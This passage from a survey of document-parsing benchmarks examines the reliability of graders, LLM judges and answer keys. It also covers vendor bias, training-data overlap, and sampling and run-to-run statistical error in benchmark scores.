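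With 70 questions, the margin of error on an agent's score is about seven to ten points either way. Each question depends on a figure that can be checked against the page's totals. This requirement makes faint digits more common in the test than in ordinary reports, so misreading probably causes a smaller share of failures on those reports. All the documents are U.S. Treasury records in English. No people took the test, so nobody knows how many of the faint digits a careful person would read correctly.

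Most of the AI agents that checked the answer keys used Claude Opus 5.5, which then ranked first. This could have biased the results in its favor, but the risk is smaller because programs had computed the keys from the documents and the researchers reviewed every question. The researchers also have commercial interests because they work for Veris AI, which makes the simulated Dropbox, and they released the benchmark with Reducto. Running the same agents with a second document reader, and again with checked transcriptions of the pages, would show how many of the misread digits were Reducto's errors.

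## Checks on graders, answer keys and rankings

TreasuryQA Bench could check its answer key against totals printed in the Treasury's tables. Most page and chart benchmarks have no such check. If a model scores 85%, some of the missing 15 points may come from a grader that rejected correct answers or from mistakes in the key. If another model scores 87%, its two-point lead may be due to chance.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

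In *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026), three people rated 518 parsed tables from 0 to 10 by comparing each with the correct version. They judged whether the parsed table kept the values, the headings and the links between them. The table below shows how closely several automatic graders followed the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The third row covers one part of *SCORE* (2025), a framework that grades the position and the text of cells separately, using edit distance for the text.

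| Grader | Correlation (Pearson) | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Cost per 1,000 tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEDS | 0.68 | 0.72 | – |
| GriTS (structure and text averaged) | 0.70 | 0.77 | – |
| SCORE, cell text | 0.64 | 0.66 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.89 | $7.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.93 | 0.88 | $0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 | 0.89 | $0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.81 | 0.80 | $0.28 |
| Mistral Small | 0.76 | 0.80 | $0.28 |

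All eight LLM judges in the study beat every formula, though the weakest were only slightly better than GriTS at ranking tables. Edit distance does much better on running text than on tables. On text, Nguyen and Zang found a rank correlation of 0.93 with English readers' ratings. Tables are harder because a parser can change many characters harmlessly, for instance by repeating a merged heading in each column, while losing a decimal point turns 1.12 into 112 with a single edit.

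The choice of grader affects which parser looks better. On a separate set of 451 tables, MinerU2.5 and the general model Qwen3-VL-235B both had a TEDS of 0.78, but Gemma 4 gave them 6.5 and 8.4 out of 10.

The human ratings were not fully independent of the models. To help people spot small errors in large tables, the rating screen showed possible differences marked by Claude Opus 4.6, so the raters may have missed the same errors as Claude. Horn and Keuper reply that two judges that hadn't marked any differences did almost as well as Claude, but this is only partly reassuring because different models may miss the same errors. The best judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.95, compared with only 0.81 to 0.91 for the human raters. All the tables also came from scientific papers, so the study doesn't show how well the judges would grade other tables, such as balance sheets.

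### How reliable LLM judges are

The main argument for LLM judges is that they accept equivalent output without a rule for every case. A scoring formula may mark "N/A" wrong where the page has a dash. When Doulcet and colleagues made harmless changes to correct tables, such as adding extra HTML tags, the original ParseBench table score fell in 80% of the tests. Their new table score never fell, but they had tuned it on tests of this kind.

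Model judges are cheap to use. Horn and Keuper graded all 451 tables with Gemma 4 for about ten cents. A bigger concern is that judges can accept near misses. In the TreasuryQA Bench study, the judge marked 32 wrong answers as correct, most of them one digit off.

Horn and Keuper's judges were also given the correct table. A judge without a reference has to read the page and may misread it, as a parser does. Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026), in *The false positive problem*, tested this with 538 tables. They rendered each table's HTML as an image, so the two matched and any error a judge reported was a false alarm. They then put one error into each table and asked the judges again.

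The judges reported errors in tables that had been transcribed perfectly. One table contained the misprint "Pre-Primany", and five judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, rejected the faithful transcription because they claimed the image showed "Pre-Primary". Claude Opus 4.8 was still the best choice for avoiding false alarms, with a rate less than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna also raised fairly few false alarms, but it had trouble finding real errors. A low false-alarm rate therefore means little without a count of the real errors the judge caught.

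A judge model may give the same output different scores when it grades it more than once. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) had a model transcribe each table and then revise its work seven times, while a judge scored every version without a reference. Scoring the same version three times gave the same result only 68.6% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. On the financial tables, the judge gave equal scores to 42% of the pairs of versions whose TEDS differed by at least 0.05.

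For the financial tables, choosing the version with the highest judge score gave slightly worse results, on average, than keeping the first version. For tables from OmniDocBench, it gave slightly better results, but achieved at most 28% of the improvement possible from always picking the best one. Some disagreements between the judge and TEDS were about conventions. For example, the answer key put a section label in an ordinary cell, while the judge treated a full-width heading as correct. Kim measured quality by TEDS, without human ratings, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be faults of TEDS. The ties and the changing scores are a problem whichever measure is right. However, the versions were often very similar, and telling two different parsers apart should be easier.

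Billa and colleagues recommend asking which of two outputs is better, since that is harder to get wrong than scoring one output alone. But in Kim's tests, comparing versions in pairs did no better than choosing at random. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. That study used summaries, not tables, but it is easy to run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

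### What a slight tilt does to rankings

The parser company Reducto tested the benchmarks themselves in November 2026. Its *Introducing BenchBench* describes running eight parsers on up to 500 pages from each of 12 public benchmarks. Reducto then tilted the same pages by 2 to 4 degrees, as a copier or phone camera might, and ran the parsers again. The tilted text was still easy to read.

Crooked scans lowered parsers' scores by a median of 2.2%, yet first place changed on six of the 12 benchmarks. On nine, the original gap between first and second place was smaller than the median parser's loss.

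The tilt may not have caused all of these changes. Some of the leaders might also have swapped places in a second run on the upright pages, but Reducto gives no results for one.

BenchBench also contains examples of harsh grading by ParseBench-2. One page has a regression table with a standard error under each estimated coefficient. A parser kept every number but put each standard error in the same cell as its coefficient instead of in a separate row, and it scored zero. Under ParseBench-2's cap for serious errors, one layout difference repeated in every cell can probably reduce the score to zero. A person could easily use the parser's table, but software that expects one number per cell might not be able to. Some penalty is therefore reasonable, but a zero gives this output the same score as a blank page.

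Reducto prefers to grade with PAIR, an LLM judge that sees the upright page and all eight outputs without the vendors' names. An outside team compared 300 pairs of outputs, and PAIR matched the human verdict in 84% of the cases where both picked a winner. With PAIR as the grader, tilting the page changed who ranked first on only two benchmarks.

Reducto wrote the judge and sells one of the eight parsers, and its parser wins most comparisons under that judge, as the company points out. The stable first places are therefore weak evidence that PAIR is accurate, since a judge that consistently favored one parser's style would also produce a stable winner, even with the names hidden.

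In reply, Reducto offers checks with other judges on 24 cases, presumably the 12 benchmarks with upright and with tilted pages. Two one-line prompts each gave the same winner as PAIR in 22 cases. The winner was the same in all 24 cases with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra as the judge model, but in only 15 with Gemini 4 Argon. The result therefore doesn't depend much on Reducto's prompt wording, but it does depend on the judge model. The checks don't show whether Gemini or the other two models are closer to human opinion.

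Doulcet and colleagues tested the PAIR prompt with a smaller judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The judge usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one, but when both outputs had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error in 29% of comparisons. This test has its own weaknesses. It used one page per type of error and one verdict per comparison. Doulcet and colleagues also decided which errors were more serious, and they work for LlamaIndex, a competitor of Reducto.

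Vendors tend to do well on their own tests, as LlamaIndex did on ParseBench-2 and Extend on RealDocBench. Reducto is sixth on ParseBench-2 but has the top score on RD-TableBench, which it created, according to Reducto's *Document AI Benchmark*. This can happen without cheating, because a company collects the kinds of pages its customers send and fixes the errors it considers serious, and those choices shape both its parser and its benchmark.

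*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* uses three versions of OmniDocBench and warns that their pages and annotations differ, so scores from different versions aren't comparable even though they share the benchmark's name.

### Errors in answer keys

MMLongBench-Doc is a set of 1,082 questions about long PDFs, including financial reports. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) changed 106 of those entries, almost 10%. In 26 of them, the recorded answer was wrong. For instance, Amazon's allowance for returns fell from 156 to 62, but the answer key gave the change as 60.3% instead of −60.3%. Another 19 questions had two defensible readings. A question about a company's "total debt" has several possible answers, depending on whether leases and short-term borrowings count. Ten questions were about a document that was missing because a different PDF had its file name.

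The benchmark also treated missing items inconsistently. When a page contained none of the items to be counted, the answer key gave 0 for some questions and "Not answerable" for very similar ones. A model that always gave one of these replies would lose marks on the questions that expected the other, however well it read the page.

Zhang examined questions that one system had answered confidently but that were marked wrong, which is where errors in the answer key are easiest to find. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of how common errors are, and a random sample would probably contain fewer. But this method misses any question where the system and the key made the same mistake, and Zhang left about 95 other disputed answers unchanged for lack of proof. Because the corrections start from one system's failures, they will probably raise that system's score more than those of other systems.

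Wrong answer keys distort the scores of strong models most. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and the grader therefore rejects correct answers to those questions. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly would score 47.5%, and most of its lost points would come from its own errors. A model that answers 99% correctly would score 94%, and about five of its six lost points would come from the key. Someone looking only at the scores would overestimate how much the stronger model could still improve.

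Error rates in other audits vary widely, partly because the audits count different things. The audit of OmniDocBench mentioned earlier found errors in 12% of the scored blocks. For *VL-DocIR* (2026), a test of finding the right pages in long documents, people checked 800 entries and found problems in 54 (6.75%). In some cases the key listed an irrelevant page, so a search that found every relevant page would still look incomplete.

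Chart labels can have far fewer errors. For *ChartGalaxy++* (2026), two experts checked the uncorrected annotations and found errors in 27 of 21,856 pieces of text that contained digits, or 0.12%. If a chart has 40 such labels and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9988⁴⁰, or about 5%. Errors at this rate would hardly affect a benchmark that tests one label per chart, but they would matter if models had to transcribe every label correctly.

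A test's questions can be wrong, as well as its answers. *ChartREG++* (2026) reports that some questions in a test set built from ChartQA refer to things the chart doesn't show. One is about Welsh GDP growth, but its chart has no figures for Wales.

### When models draft the references

Typing out a dense page takes a long time, so benchmark builders often have a model write the first draft. In ParseBench, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus to draft the tables and Gemini Flash to draft the chart values. Gemini also transcribed the text. A model then compared the transcription with the page and suggested corrections, which a person accepted or rejected. These steps were repeated until the person had no more changes. HTML tables are hard to edit reliably by hand, so people described each table correction in ordinary language and another model made the edit.

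People who compare a model's draft with the page should notice a missing paragraph, an invented sentence or columns in the wrong order, but they can more easily miss a plausible wrong digit. If the model reads a faint 4,980 as 4,960, a reviewer who sees 4,960 in the draft may read the page the same way. The answer key would then favour parsers that make the same mistake, as with the OCR references for MultiFinBen's Spanish pages. Models related to the one that wrote the draft are the most likely to benefit.

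ParseBench's results show no obvious favouritism towards the model that drafted its text references. That model, Gemini 3 Flash, came only seventh of 14 on text. An advantage of a point or two might not be visible in the ranking.

For ParseBench-2, Doulcet and colleagues revised the annotations and reviewed each parser's lowest-scoring pages at least three times. This is a good way to find references that penalise correct output, but it misses references with the same mistake as the parser's output, because those pages score high and nobody reviews them again.

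*MDPBench* adds an independent reviewer, who passes each document or sends it back after one annotator has corrected the models' drafts. This is better, but the reviewer still starts from text that a model wrote. Review also doesn't measure the error rate. *VELD-QA* (2026), a set of 15,000 questions written by professional annotators, acknowledges this about its own checks and doesn't treat the acceptance rates as estimates of accuracy. To measure the error rate, two people could transcribe a random sample of pages without seeing the draft, then settle their differences by checking the original.

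### Overlap with training data

A model may have seen the test pages, or even the answers, during training. Horn and Keuper note that several table collections come from PubMed, an archive of medical papers that is also common in the training data of OCR models and VLMs. Reports from large listed companies carry a similar risk. The developers of most large models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom confirm or rule out an overlap.

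Testing on new material reduces the risk that a model saw the test in training. Horn and Keuper took tables from papers posted in December 2025, which they say is later than all the parsers they tested, and placed them on newly generated pages. Future models can train on these pages too, but the same program can build a new set from later papers. But the pages are clean and consist of scientific tables surrounded by meaningless filler text, so they don't resemble a scanned annual report.

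For well-known documents, a researcher could change the figures and reprint the page. If a company's real revenue was 48,213 and the altered page shows 51,874, a model that answers 48,213 is using memory instead of reading the page. Comparing scores on the original and altered pages would show how much memory had raised the model's score.

### Sampling error

Any test contains only some of the questions that its builders could have asked. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

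margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 60% accuracy on 100 questions, this gives

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

or almost 10 points either way, so the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Four times as many questions would halve the margin. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,300 questions.

The formula is unreliable for very high scores. For 97 correct answers out of 100, it puts the upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, which *VL-DocIR* uses for its audit, avoids this and gives 91.5% to 99.0%. Many leading models now score in this range on the easier benchmarks, so 100 questions are too few to tell them apart.

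Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing the intervals around their scores, but it requires each model's individual answers. Suppose one model gets 66 of 100 questions right and the other gets 60. If the first solved six questions that the second missed, and the second solved none that the first missed, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If instead the first solved 20 that the second missed, and the second solved 14 that the first missed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, which is a good reason for benchmark builders to publish every answer.

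Questions from the same document aren't independent either. A model that misunderstands one company's chart style may fail on all of that company's charts. If each document supplies *m* pages and results within a document have a correlation of *r*, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent pages. ParseBench has 568 chart pages from 99 documents, or 5.7 per document. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, those pages would be worth about 235 independent ones, and the margin of error would be more than one and a half times what the simple formula gives.

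### Variation between runs

A model's answer to the same question can also vary between runs, and a single run doesn't show how much. VLMBench's *How well do frontier models read documents?* (2026) therefore asks each of its 550 questions, on material such as leases and financial statements, up to 30 times per model. It reports consistency separately from accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

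Thirty runs of 550 questions produce 16,500 answers per model, but these provide less information than answers to 16,500 different questions. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of less than one point for a score of 60%. If a model gives the same answer to a question in nearly every run, the real margin is about four points, the same as for a single run. Halving that margin would take about 2,200 questions, however many times the model answered each one.
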